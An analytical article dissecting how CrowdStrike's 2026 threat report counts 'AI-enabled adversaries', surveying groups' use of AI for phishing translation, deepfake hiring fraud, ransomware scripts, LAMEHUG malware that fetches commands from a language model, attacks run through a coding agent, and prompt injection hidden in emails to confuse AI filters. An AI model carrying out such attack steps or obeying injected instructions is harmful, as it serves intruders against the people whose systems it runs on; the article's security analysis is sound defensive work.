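# How CrowdStrike defines and counts AI-enabled adversaries behind its 89% figure

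## The CrowdStrike report and its 89% claim

CrowdStrike, a computer-security company based in Austin, Texas, publishes a yearly survey of cyberattacks. In the introduction to its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the company reports an "89% increase in the number of attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" from 2024 to 2025. CrowdStrike uses "adversary" to mean a hacking group that it has named and tracks. The figure also appears in the chief executive's foreword, the overview of trends, the chapter on AI and the key takeaways of the separate executive summary.

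The arithmetic is that of any year-over-year change:

percentage increase = (attacks in 2025 − attacks in 2024) ÷ attacks in 2024 × 100

For every 100 such attacks in 2024, there were 189 in 2025. The percentage alone doesn't show how common these attacks are. A rise from 10,000 attacks to 18,900 is an 89% increase, and a rise from 9 to 17 also rounds to 89%.

The 89% figure is a rate of growth, not the share of all cyberattacks that these groups carry out. People can easily misread it as meaning that 89% of attacks now involve AI. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake with another figure in the report. According to the report, the number of zero-day vulnerabilities (software flaws for which no fix yet existed) that attackers exploited before public disclosure rose by 42%. In its press release of 24 February 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) instead wrote that 42% of vulnerabilities "were exploited before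 public disclosure", a much more alarming claim.

### The company and its yearly report

CrowdStrike sells security software and services. Its main product, Falcon, is a cloud-based platform that uses a sensor, a small program customers install on their computers. The sensor checks for signs of an attack and sends records of activity, known as telemetry, to CrowdStrike. Customers can add modules that protect user accounts, cloud systems and online business applications. The company also sells research on hacking groups and a round-the-clock service in which its staff search customers' systems for intruders. Its consultants investigate breaches and stage mock attacks to test clients' defences.

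CrowdStrike's annual Global Threat Report covers the previous year. The 2026 edition, subtitled "Year of the Evasive Adversary", has 58 pages and is free to download. The company's Counter Adversary Operations division, which combines its intelligence analysts and threat hunters, provides the analysis. AI is one of six themes and takes up seven pages. The other five are ransomware, Chinese groups' attacks on network edge devices, software supply chain attacks, zero-day flaws and attacks on cloud services.

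The last nine pages describe CrowdStrike and what it sells. One product is a subscription to the company's intelligence on hacking groups, which CrowdStrike promises will help customers "defend against AI-powered adversaries". The company thus has a commercial interest in readers taking such groups seriously. That doesn't show the 89% is wrong, and CrowdStrike can see activity inside its customers' systems that outside researchers cannot. But this interest makes it more important that readers can check the number, and the report does little to help them do so.

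### Groups and what they do

At the end of 2025, CrowdStrike was tracking 281 adversaries, including 24 it had named that year, and 150 "active malicious activity clusters and emerging threat groups". The trade news site CyberScoop reports the two totals separately in *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes*, and they are best kept apart. In the security trade, an activity cluster generally means a set of related hostile actions that analysts have not yet tied to an established group.

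The report also uses a broader term, "threat actor", which covers named groups, unnamed groups and unidentified attackers. In the chapter on AI, CrowdStrike writes that most "threat actors" that adopted AI increased their attack volume, and in the next sentence gives the 89% figure for "adversaries". The report does not make clear whether the two terms are synonyms here. If they are, the count may include some of the 150 clusters and unidentified attackers, but otherwise it excludes them all.

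CrowdStrike uses four words to describe what these groups do but does not define any of them. The meanings below are the ones commonly used in cybersecurity.

| Unit | Usual meaning | CrowdStrike's use of it for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Any hostile operation against a target; the loosest of the four | Attacks by Chinese groups on logistics firms rose 85% |
| Incident | An event that defenders record and treat as a security problem | Incidents with fake "prove you are human" tests rose 563% |
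| Intrusion | An attacker's unauthorised activity inside one organisation's systems | The ransomware group PUNK SPIDER carried out 198 intrusions |
| Detection | A finding of suspicious activity by security software or a human hunter | 82% of detections involved no malware |

The choice of unit can change a total by orders of magnitude. For example, FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group that CrowdStrike describes as using AI, placed more than 30 malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, between January and May 2025. Its operators posed as recruiters and asked software developers to review or improve a project as part of a job application, which led the developers to run the malicious code. Downloads passed 8,000, probably because other programs had incorporated the packages. An analyst could count this as one campaign, more than 30 packages, an unstated number of intrusions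 at separate organisations, or thousands of downloads. Any of these units is defensible if the analyst uses the same one in both years.

A single intrusion can also set off many detections, while an attempt that the software blocks may produce a detection but no intrusion. A percentage for one unit therefore need not hold for another. Yet CrowdStrike uses the terms rather loosely. The report gives 38% growth in Chinese groups' "targeted intrusion activity", which CrowdStrike calls a 38% increase in "intrusions" in its blog post of the same day. Similarly, its press release uses "operations" and "activity" in place of "attacks" for the 89% figure.

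### How CrowdStrike names groups

Every adversary has a two-word name in capitals. The second word, usually an animal, places the group by country or by motive:

- SPIDER marks eCrime, CrowdStrike's term for groups that seek money.
- BEAR marks Russia.
- CHOLLIMA, a winged horse of Korean legend, marks North Korea.
- PANDA marks China.

The full scheme has 17 such words. Fifteen stand for countries, such as KITTEN for Iran and TIGER for India. The other two, SPIDER and JACKAL, stand for motives. JACKAL is for hacktivists, who attack for a political or social cause. CrowdStrike calls groups with ties to a government "state-nexus", or "China-nexus" or "Russia-nexus" when it specifies the country. The first word of a name only distinguishes one group from another. PUNK SPIDER and SCATTERED SPIDER are both criminal groups, but sharing the word SPIDER doesn't imply a link between them.

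CrowdStrike's *2020 Global Threat Report* (2020) reported 131 adversaries and 11 categories, so the number of tracked groups has more than doubled in six editions. Some of that growth must come from new groups and some from CrowdStrike detecting more of the groups that already existed, but the totals do not separate the two.

CrowdStrike's animal names don't describe a group's methods, and no animal stands for AI use. The label "AI-enabled" applies across the animal categories, and the four groups highlighted in CrowdStrike's main chart on AI are two SPIDERs, a BEAR and a CHOLLIMA. None is a PANDA, though CrowdStrike does write that Chinese intelligence services used AI to create credible consulting firms to approach former US government employees. It gives no adversary name for that operation, and it is unclear whether such a case could be included in a count of attacks "by AI-enabled adversaries".

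Under this naming system, any count by group also depends on attribution, the judgement that a particular group carried out a particular attack. When CrowdStrike's analysts cannot make that judgement, they cannot credit the attack to a named adversary.

### What the report leaves out

Neither the full report nor the executive summary defines "AI-enabled", lists the groups behind the 89%, gives the number of attacks in either year, or describes the method.

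CrowdStrike does not define "AI-enabled", although its footnotes define "unmanaged system" (one without security software on it) and "ORB network" (a chain of hijacked devices and rented servers that hides where traffic comes from). The company also uses "AI-enabled" in several senses. It writes of AI-enabled adversaries and AI-enabled techniques, but also of "AI-enabled security workflows", where the AI belongs to the defenders.

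CrowdStrike describes seven named adversaries as users or likely users of AI, four in the chart and three more in the text, and presents them as examples. Readers can't tell from the report whether the 89% is based on these seven, on several dozen or on some other selection from the 281.

The lack of totals matters most for checking, because readers can't verify the 89% increase without a starting or final count. The same report gives enough data for such calculations with two other figures. CrowdStrike reports that average breakout time, the time a criminal intruder needs to get from the first compromised machine to another, was 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 in 2025. Dividing 48 by 29 gives about 1.65, which matches the 65% increase in speed that the company announces. Readers can also use the two times to describe the change as a fall of about 40%. For PUNK SPIDER, the report gives 198 intrusions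 in 2025 and a rise of 134%, which implies about 85 the year before. The 198 is the only attack count the report contains for any single group.

Earlier publications do not obviously provide the 2024 figure from which the 89% is calculated. The web page for CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025), which covered 2024, does not include it. None of the page's six key findings, which include 442% growth in voice phishing between the two halves of the year, concerns AI-enabled adversaries.

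CrowdStrike comes closest to explaining its method in one line on the download page for the 2026 report, which gives the source as its Counter Adversary Operations team's "proprietary threat intelligence gathered in 2025". The line does not explain how the team decided that a group was using AI, what it counted as one attack, or how it treated 2024, which the line does not mention. The page for CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), a companion publication from August, has an only slightly fuller line headed "Methodology & Source". It gives the period, from July 2025 to June 2026, and adds that some statistics may cover only part of it.

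CrowdStrike used to disclose more about its methods. The 2020 edition had a "Methodology" page describing the four parts of the company that supplied its information. It also defined "malware-free attacks" as those in which the attacker's initial tactic wrote no file or piece of a file to disk. When average breakout time rose that year from 4 hours 37 minutes to 9 hours, the company explained that it was seeing many more criminal attacks, which tended to move more slowly than those of state groups. Without that explanation, readers might have concluded that attackers in general were slowing down. A year earlier, *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019) stated that CrowdStrike's ranking of groups by speed covered intrusions in which the company had detected movement to another system and could attribute the activity.

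These older notes did not fully explain the methods either. The 2020 page mostly describes the company's teams and technology, and an outsider could not have reproduced the numbers from it. But the 2019 sentence on breakout time gives a rule for what to include, and an equally short rule for the 89% would remove much of the present uncertainty.

Without a definition, three questions stay open. The first is whether a criminal group that used AI to translate a lure into Ukrainian, as RENAISSANCE SPIDER did, counts as AI-enabled in the same way as a group that relies on AI throughout its operations. The second is which attacks CrowdStrike counted, since "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" could mean every attack by such a group or only those in which analysts found AI in use. The third is what explains the rise. AI may have allowed these groups to attack more often, but groups that were already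 growing may also have been the ones that adopted it, and CrowdStrike may have become better at noticing its use. CrowdStrike's statement that most threat actors with AI in their operations increased their attack volume is compatible with all three explanations.

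## The uses of AI that the report groups together

CrowdStrike never explicitly defines "AI-enabled", so the best clue to its meaning is where the 89% figure appears. The figure comes at the end of a short introduction titled "AI-enhanced threats" in the chapter on AI. The headings that follow are social engineering, information operations and technical operations. A group probably counts as AI-enabled if it uses AI in ways like those described under these headings.

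CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025), published six months earlier, used the same three headings and listed typical uses under each. The headings group uses by the attacker's purpose rather than by what the AI model does, so one task can appear under several of them. For example, translation counts as social engineering when a criminal translates a lure for Ukrainian computer users, and as an information operation when a propagandist translates articles for foreign voters.

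CrowdStrike judges that AI in 2025 mainly improved methods attackers already had. The tools they used were also mostly ordinary. In the online forums the company monitored, users mentioned ChatGPT far more than any other model and seldom mentioned WormGPT, a model tuned for cybercrime. Both criminals and law-abiding people used those forums, so the mentions are better evidence of popularity than of misuse.

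### Social engineering

Social engineering means getting into a system by deceiving people rather than by defeating its software. The most common form is phishing, in which attackers send messages that seem to come from someone the recipient trusts. For decades attackers did this without AI, writing the messages themselves or adapting templates, and clumsy language often gave them away. With a language model, they can write fluently in languages they don't speak. CrowdStrike also describes AI tools that build the fake web pages the messages link to, send spam and help attackers research their targets.

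According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails than on traditional ones. In leaked chats, members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discussed using ChatGPT to draft phishing messages. In its 2025 hunting report, CrowdStrike said the Iranian group CHARMING KITTEN had likely used AI for phishing, based on the structure of its messages and other companies' reporting. The 2026 chapter on AI doesn't mention the group.

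The 2026 chapter instead includes RENAISSANCE SPIDER, a criminal group that used AI to translate "ClickFix" lures. A ClickFix lure is typically a web page with a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human. The page tells visitors to fix the problem by copying and running a command. As Microsoft explains in *Think before you ClickFix* (2025), the command then downloads malware. RENAISSANCE SPIDER's lures delivered programs that let the attackers control victims' computers remotely.

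CrowdStrike compared two of the group's lures, one from October 2024 and one from March 2025. They looked identical except for the Ukrainian translation in the later one, which still contained the words "Of course! Here's the translation of your request in Ukrainian". Someone had apparently pasted a chatbot's entire reply into the page. The group had used AI only to translate a lure it was already using five months earlier. The leftover sentence is unusually direct evidence of AI use, which a more careful operator would have deleted.

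FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the North Korean group from the npm case, uses AI much more heavily. Its members also take jobs as remote software developers under false names. The US government had already warned employers about North Korean workers doing this in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. An applicant then needed passable English, a convincing identity and enough skill and time to do the work. AI now helps with all of these. CrowdStrike (2025) reported that the group had infiltrated more than 320 companies in 12 months, using generative AI at every stage of hiring and employment.

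CrowdStrike's evidence is stronger for AI-written job applications than for AI-doctored photographs. Its 2025 hunting report cites Google and OpenAI, which both found North Korean workers using their models to draft résumés and cover letters. For the photographs, email addresses linked to the group's aliases appeared in a leaked user database from an AI photo editor, so CrowdStrike concludes only that the group could plausibly have used the editor.

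CrowdStrike considers it very likely that operators use real-time deepfakes to disguise their faces in video interviews, which could let one person interview several times for the same job. During its investigations, the company saw operators search for face-swapping terms, download a face-swapping app and pay for a premium subscription. In its account of 2024, CrowdStrike called it possible that the group generated interview answers with AI. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that operators had used its models to prepare for interview questions and complete coding tests.

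Once hired, operators use AI to write code, translate emails and answer colleagues' messages. CrowdStrike considers the tools especially important to them because they aren't fluent in English and probably hold three or four jobs at once. In 2026 CrowdStrike lists ChatGPT, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and VSCodium among the AI tools the group uses, though VSCodium is a code editor to which users can add AI extensions. Any office worker might do much of this with AI, but it becomes part of an attack because the operator has a false identity and, through the job, access to the company's systems.

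### Information operations

Information operations are campaigns to influence the public by deceptive means. They used to require many people. Before the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds for this, many of them running fake social media accounts. AI can now generate the articles, profile pictures, voices and videos they use, and adapt them for audiences in other countries.

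CrowdStrike's main example is a pro-Russia propagandist who used AI in 2024 and 2025 to make videos and websites resembling real news outlets, in campaigns targeting elections in the United States and Germany. CrowdStrike does not name the propagandist in the 2026 report, but this is probably John Mark Dougan. CrowdStrike named Dougan in its 2025 hunting report and wrote that Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence had reportedly financed his AI infrastructure. CrowdStrike also attributes the hacking group EMBER BEAR to that unit.

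The 89% may include few or none of these campaigns. A fake news site can operate without breaking into anyone's computer, so it may not set off a detection or be counted as an attack. In its 2026 report, CrowdStrike names no adversary under this heading, and none of the examples in its chart of AI use is an information operation.

### Technical operations

Technical operations cover writing malware, finding ways to exploit software flaws, and solving problems during a break-in. AI can supply code that an attacker lacks the time or knowledge to write. CrowdStrike thinks the Indian group FRANTIC TIGER likely used AI to develop malware involving file formats it had little experience with. Two criminal groups, BLIND SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER, likely used AI for files that deliver malware.

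#### PUNK SPIDER's scripts

PUNK SPIDER, which runs the Akira ransomware, used AI after breaking in. According to CrowdStrike, it used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from Veeam Backup & Replication, a backup product whose database holds passwords for other systems. An attacker can use these passwords to reach more machines, and perhaps the backups that would let a victim recover without paying. PUNK SPIDER likely used the Chinese model DeepSeek for further scripts that stopped database services and destroyed forensic evidence. Attackers commonly stop databases before encryption because a running database keeps its files locked.

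Stealing Veeam passwords was already a standard method. In its 2025 hunting report, CrowdStrike described it as common among ransomware operators that year and listed BLOCKADE SPIDER and affiliates of OCULAR SPIDER, alongside PUNK SPIDER, as groups that used it. AI may have saved PUNK SPIDER time or made up for missing skills, but CrowdStrike does not estimate how much. It writes that AI-generated scripts do not fundamentally change how groups operate, though they can significantly improve supporting tasks.

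CrowdStrike also judges that moderately resourced groups such as PUNK SPIDER gain the most from AI. A plausible reason, according to CSIS, is that these groups know enough to check and use a model's output but previously lacked the resources to match the speed and scale of the best attackers.

#### FunkLocker and RALord

Attackers who can't check the output have had worse results. CrowdStrike found that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, shared encryption flaws specific to templates generated by WormGPT. The model probably gave both developers much the same code, including the mistakes, and they may not have known enough to notice. A flaw in ransomware's encryption may let victims recover their files without paying, or it may ruin the files so that even the attacker can't restore them. CrowdStrike does not specify which kind it found.

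FunkLocker came from FunkSec, a group that appeared in late 2024 and listed more than 85 victims that December, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concluded that an inexperienced author, probably in Algeria, had written the ransomware with AI assistance. The comments in the group's published scripts were in perfect English, while its English elsewhere was very basic. The code was also oddly repetitive, with one encryption routine called from five places. Yet the author released new versions only days apart.

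The victim count should be treated with caution because some of the data FunkSec leaked came from older hacktivist campaigns. Zezula (2025), in *Decrypted*, counted 113 victims on the group's leak site but found that most samples of the ransomware did not work. His company released a free tool for recovering the files but did not say whether it relies on the flaws CrowdStrike describes. FunkSec estimated that AI contributed about 20% of its operations. RALord was also poorly made, and SonicWall's *Nova RaaS* describes it as so crude that it tried to encrypt itself.

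AI seems to have helped a weak programmer become the month's most prolific ransomware operator, by the group's own count. CrowdStrike doesn't link either program to a named adversary, so attacks that used them may fall outside the 89% figure.

#### FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG

In the cases above, people used AI to prepare something and then used the result. LAMEHUG, malware that CrowdStrike attributes to the Russian group FANCY BEAR, queried a language model while it was running on the victim's computer. CERT-UA's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a notice from Ukraine's national computer emergency team, describes how it arrived. Government bodies received emails that appeared to come from a ministry representative, sent from an account the attackers had taken over. The attached archive held a program with a document's name. After a victim opened it, the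 program worked as follows:

1. It sent prewritten requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a freely available coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the AI hosting service Hugging Face.
2. The model replied with Windows commands.
3. The program ran the commands, which recorded details of the computer and its network and copied documents from the user's folders.
4. It sent the results to servers under the attackers' control.

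Ordinary malware of this kind contains its commands, so security software can find them by examining the file. CrowdStrike suggests FANCY BEAR may have wanted to avoid this check. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, LAMEHUG was the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack in this way.

CrowdStrike found no "meaningful increase in effectiveness or sophistication" in LAMEHUG over traditional malware. Its requests to the model were simple, and the attackers had set the model to give predictable answers, which removed much of the variety that might have helped hide the program. LAMEHUG also had no way to stay on a computer for long. CrowdStrike regards it as an experiment. A network that blocks the outside AI service also stops the malware from getting its commands, a drawback CrowdStrike doesn't discuss.

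CERT-UA linked the attack to FANCY BEAR, which it calls APT28, with "moderate confidence", a qualification that CrowdStrike's 2026 report omits. At a briefing covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*, Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter adversary operations, predicted more use of AI in malware.

### Where the uses fall in an attack

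Security analysts often divide an attack into a kill chain, a sequence of stages from preparation to the final theft or damage. CrowdStrike's main chart on AI has five stages, whose names match categories in MITRE ATT&CK. The table matches the chart's examples to these stages based on their descriptions.

| Stage | What the attacker does | AI use in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Resource development | Prepares identities, tools and other materials | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's fake personas; RENAISSANCE SPIDER's translated lures |
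| Execution | Runs hostile code on the victim's system | PUNK SPIDER's AI-generated scripts |
| Defense evasion | Avoids detection | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA's coding assistants, which help its workers pass as genuine employees |
| Discovery | Learns about a system from inside | FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG |
| Collection | Gathers data to steal | FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG |

The MITRE catalogue had 14 such categories in 2025, and the chart leaves out some relevant ones. It omits initial access, the stage at which a phishing message gets an attacker into a system, even though CrowdStrike's chief executive puts phishing first among the activities that AI accelerated. It also omits credential access, although PUNK SPIDER's scripts stole passwords. The chart is therefore best read as a set of examples rather than a complete account of AI use.

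Reconnaissance is harder to place because CrowdStrike uses the word for two activities. In MITRE's scheme, reconnaissance is research on a target to plan an attack, such as finding out who works at a company, while learning about a computer from inside it is "discovery". CrowdStrike puts AI-assisted research for phishing under social engineering. It puts LAMEHUG's survey of infected computers under technical operations and calls it reconnaissance, but the chart labels the same activity as discovery. The 2025 hunting report also put research on an organisation's staff, systems and weaknesses under technical operations.

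CrowdStrike's press release groups the uses in yet another way, as reconnaissance, credential theft and evasion. Only evasion is among the chart's five stages. The choice of categories could change the total if analysts used them to decide which groups or attacks to count, but not if the categories only served to organise examples.

### From translation to AI agents

The uses differ most in how much they leave to the AI. RENAISSANCE SPIDER used it only to translate text, which a person then pasted into a web page. PUNK SPIDER had models write code, but people broke into the network and ran the scripts. With LAMEHUG, the model's answer went straight to the victim's computer without a person handling it, though the attackers had set the requests in advance.

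An AI agent can also choose its next step based on the result of the last one. CrowdStrike writes that some attackers ran operations through Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, with tools connected by the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI models to other software. These tools need little human oversight. CrowdStrike doesn't name the attackers or say how many cases there were. Its description fits an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. CSIS writes that an AI agent reportedly did most of the tasks in that campaign, from reconnaissance to stealing data, and that the operators were probably a Chinese state-sponsored group.

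CrowdStrike wrote that attackers had "evidently not adopted these methods at scale", so agents working with little supervision can hardly account for much of the 89% increase between 2024 and 2025. It attributed the limited adoption partly to models still making errors that people had to catch. It expected this constraint to weaken and well-resourced groups to keep working towards autonomous attacks. By August 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) was describing AI as "embedded across modern adversary operations", so its remarks on 2025 should not be taken as a description of the present.

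More autonomy did not necessarily make AI more useful to an attacker. LAMEHUG was technically new but had no clear advantage over ordinary malware. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA relied largely on translation, writing and coding tools that millions of people use, and got its workers into hundreds of companies. The group might have managed some of this without AI, but it is the stronger example of AI in regular use. CSIS similarly argues that the most consequential operations come from adding AI to established methods at scale.

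### Attacks on AI and the use of AI as bait

CrowdStrike puts two other kinds of activity under separate headings, after "AI-enhanced threats". In neither does the attacker need to use AI.

The report includes attacks on AI systems. From April 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a platform for building AI agents, to steal credentials and install malware, including ransomware. Others published a fake version of a tool that connects AI agents to the Postmark email service. The fake tool secretly forwarded users' emails to the attackers. CrowdStrike also discusses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. In one reported case, a phishing email contained hidden text meant to confuse an AI-based email filter. CrowdStrike had not seen such techniques work consistently at scale.

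The other is the use of AI's popularity as bait. Criminals distributed two programs, BRASH SPIDER's Doshell Stealer and COOKIE SPIDER's SHAMOS, disguised as AI models such as DeepSeek or as promotional material for fake AI projects. Both groups therefore appear in the chapter on AI, but CrowdStrike doesn't describe either as using AI. On the most natural reading, such attacks alone would not make a group "AI-enabled".

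CrowdStrike doesn't apply these categories consistently. Its report lists malicious code packages that turned victims' own AI tools against them under technical operations, but its press release presents the same case, which affected more than 90 organisations, as an attack on AI tools. The LAMEHUG malware also fits two categories. FANCY BEAR used a language model inside it and, according to MITRE ATT&CK, gave some copies the file names of AI image generators, using the appeal of AI to get people to open them.

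## What makes a group "AI-enabled"

CrowdStrike presumably calls a group "AI-enabled" because its analysts have found the group using AI. The analysts must also have decided how much use was enough and how sure they had to be. The table lists four rules they could have applied. Its last column covers the seven named groups that CrowdStrike's 2026 report describes as users or likely users of AI, based on what the company has published about them.

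| Rule | What analysts would need to find | Which of the seven would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | One case of AI use in an operation | All seven, if "likely" is good enough |
| Repeated use | AI in several operations, or as a routine | FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, PUNK SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER |
| Important use | AI doing work that the attack depended on | Arguably all seven, since lures, delivery files and stolen passwords all matter to an attack |
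| New capability | Something the group could not have done without AI | Perhaps FAMOUS CHOLLIMA and FRANTIC TIGER |

### The rule that fits best

The 89% figure comes straight after a sentence about threat actors that "have integrated AI into their operations". "Integrated" normally implies routine use, but CrowdStrike's examples suggest a looser standard. It describes FANCY BEAR's LAMEHUG malware as an experiment, and the only AI use it reports for RENAISSANCE SPIDER is translating lures, yet both groups appear in its main chart on AI. In a blog post on the report, CrowdStrike writes only that adversaries "explored" the use of AI in social engineering and information operations. The company may know of more AI use than it has published, but on the published evidence, a strict test of repeated use would exclude FANCY BEAR.

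Requiring a new capability fits worst. Few groups would pass, since CrowdStrike judges that AI mainly improved existing methods.

Whether CrowdStrike counts any use of AI or only important use is harder to tell, because most of the published examples would qualify either way. A case from 2024 suggests that any use counts. NITRO SPIDER, a criminal group, spreads malware through search-engine advertisements. It sent visitors who had not clicked on one of its advertisements to decoy websites with text and pictures from a language model. The decoys helped hide the operation from outsiders, but victims never needed to see them. The *2025 Global Threat Report* still lists them as an example of AI in malicious operations.

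"AI-enabled" therefore most probably means CrowdStrike has found at least one use of AI in a group's operations. Talking about using AI would not be enough. For example, the 2025 report mentions a Latin American criminal who discussed using AI to learn to write malware, and the Iranian government's hopes of using language models to find software flaws, but neither had yet amounted to an operation.

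CrowdStrike has since moved closer to an explicit criterion by matching the activity in its 2026 hunting report to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attack techniques that involve AI. One entry, "Obtain Capabilities: Generative AI", covers attackers who use a model to write code or commands. Outsiders can look up the entry and argue about whether a case fits. But the matching covers July 2025 to June 2026, and CrowdStrike doesn't link it to the 89% figure.

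The hunting report also separates "AI-enabled" from "AI-targeted" techniques, which supports the view that attacking an AI system does not by itself make a group AI-enabled. But elsewhere in the report, CrowdStrike explains the 89% by saying that attackers used AI to scale their operations and also targeted AI infrastructure, so it doesn't seem to distinguish between the two when it summarises the figure.

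### How analysts find out

Analysts can't see most of attackers' AI use. An attacker who asks a chatbot for a script does so on their own computer, and CrowdStrike's software can detect only the finished script, once it reaches a customer's machine. In the 2025 report, CrowdStrike acknowledged its "limited direct visibility" into adversaries' use of language models. Analysts have to rely on indirect evidence, AI companies' disclosures, or attackers' mistakes.

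#### Traces in code and text

The ransomware group APT INC used an unusual script to destroy data on a victim's machine in 2024. CrowdStrike concluded that a language model had likely written it because of the formatting of its comments, its similarity to other models' output, and the absence of any public code it could have come from. None of these is conclusive, since a tidy human programmer could have written the same script.

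CrowdStrike describes similar signs in its 2026 hunting report. It attributes some reverse shells (programs that connect a victim's computer back to the attacker) to language models, and notes their "professional commenting" and ability to reconnect after a failure. Good programmers wrote such code long before ChatGPT, so these signs are more persuasive when the code is much better than the group's other work, as with FunkSec's perfect English comments.

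Mistakes can be better evidence of AI use than signs of quality, which are easier to remove because an attacker can ask the model to leave out the comments. RENAISSANCE SPIDER, for example, left behind a chatbot reply. FunkLocker and RALord both contain WormGPT flaws, which are hard to explain unless both developers used the model or copied from someone who had.

#### Calls to a model

Malware that queries a model while running must contain or fetch the request and have a way to contact the model. Analysts found both in LAMEHUG. These traces are about the firmest technical evidence available, but they exist only for the few programs that work this way.

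Calls to a model can also be misleading evidence of how an intruder used AI, because some criminals steal access to AI to sell it. In May 2026, a cloud account stolen by an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. CrowdStrike thinks most of them came from the intruder's customers. The intruder was abusing AI, but may not have used it to carry out the break-in.

In a smaller case, CrowdStrike deliberately exposed login details in a public code repository to see who would use them. Someone used them to try to reach Anthropic's Claude 3 in seven cloud regions. CrowdStrike does not say what the person wanted the model for.

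#### Disclosures, leaks and admissions

AI companies can see what attackers typed and sometimes publish it, as OpenAI and Google did for North Korean IT workers. Their evidence covers only their own services, so it misses any use of a downloaded model, such as DeepSeek, that a group runs on its own hardware.

The rest of the evidence came to light largely by luck. Members of Black Basta discussed ChatGPT in chats that later leaked, a photo editor's leaked user database contained addresses linked to FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, and FunkSec told people it used AI. Police could find the same kind of record on a seized computer, but CrowdStrike's chapter on AI cites no such seizure.

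To label a group AI-enabled, CrowdStrike needs to know both that AI was used and which group used it. CSIS points out that AI makes different programmers' code look more alike and removes the language errors that help analysts recognise a group. An analyst could therefore be confident that a model wrote a script but less sure whose script it was.

A group without the label may therefore use AI and never have been caught. Busier groups also give analysts more chances to catch them.

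### Whether "likely" is enough

Intelligence analysts grade their judgements with words such as "likely" and "almost certainly". CrowdStrike does too, but its chapter on AI gives no percentages for these words. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, publishes a scale in *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*. On that scale, "likely" means a probability of 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%, with "high" often replacing "very". If CrowdStrike uses the words in the same way, its "highly likely" means 80–95%.

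Probability is different from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, by the security firm Sophos, defines "high confidence" as having sound arguments, consistent reporting from several good sources and few gaps. CrowdStrike states its confidence several times in its chapter on Chinese groups but never in its chapter on AI, where it indicates how probable it thinks a claim is but not how much evidence it has.

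CrowdStrike states some of its findings on AI use as facts and grades others "likely":

| Group | Stated as fact | Graded "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| PUNK SPIDER | Used scripts from Gemini | Uses scripts from DeepSeek |
| ODYSSEY SPIDER | Uses AI-generated scripts after breaking in | Used AI for malware delivery files |
| BLIND SPIDER | – | Used AI for malware delivery files |
| FRANTIC TIGER | – | Used AI to develop malware |

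BLIND SPIDER and FRANTIC TIGER are the only groups for which CrowdStrike describes every use of AI as "likely". It states at least one use as fact for FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, FANCY BEAR, RENAISSANCE SPIDER, PUNK SPIDER and ODYSSEY SPIDER. In this chapter, CrowdStrike uses "highly likely" only for other claims, such as its forecasts and its view that groups like PUNK SPIDER benefit most from AI.

BLIND SPIDER probably counts as AI-enabled. In the 2025 report, CrowdStrike described a spam campaign as its "first confirmed instance" of a criminal using "likely LLM-generated content" in malicious spam, so its analysts evidently treated a likely use as a confirmed case. They also used the qualifier inconsistently. In that report's chart, they wrote that NITRO SPIDER's decoy sites were "likely" the work of a language model, but in the text they stated this as fact. However, all four groups in the 2026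 chart have a use that CrowdStrike states as fact, so it may apply a stricter standard to some purposes than to others.

If a count includes groups graded "likely" AI users on the CIS scale, 11 to 16 of every 20 would really be users, and four to nine would not. Leaving all 20 out would be worse if the aim is to list as many real users as possible, but better if every name has to be defensible. The effect on a count of attacks depends on how active the wrongly labelled groups are, because one busy group could add more attacks than several quiet ones.

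### SparkCat and what counts as AI

SparkCat is phone malware that steals pictures. According to Kaspersky's *SparkCat trojan stealer infiltrates App Store and Google Play*, it looks for photos containing the recovery phrases that give access to cryptocurrency wallets, because people sometimes save these phrases as screenshots. The Russian security company found SparkCat in 10 Google Play apps and 11 App Store apps. The Google Play apps had more than 242,000 downloads.

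The AI in SparkCat is optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text. Kaspersky explains that the Android version uses Google's ML Kit, a ready-made library for app developers. The program reads the text in the phone's photos, compares it with a list of keywords and uploads the pictures that match. Businesses used character recognition to sort post and process cheques decades before language models existed.

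CrowdStrike lists SparkCat under "AI-enhanced threats" to show that attackers use AI for more than generating content. SparkCat would easily qualify under a rule that requires AI to be important to the attack, because without character recognition it would have to upload every photo or guess which ones to take. It would not qualify under a rule limited to generative AI, which produces text, pictures or code. The equivalent chapter in the 2025 report was explicitly about generative AI, while the 2026 chapter uses the broader term "AI" and covers both kinds.

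The broader meaning could include a lot of older crime, such as using programs that read distorted letters to pass "prove you are human" tests. CrowdStrike doesn't name a group behind SparkCat, so the case may not affect the 89% figure, but it shows that the company's idea of AI extends well beyond chatbots.

### The Nx packages and the "90 organisations"

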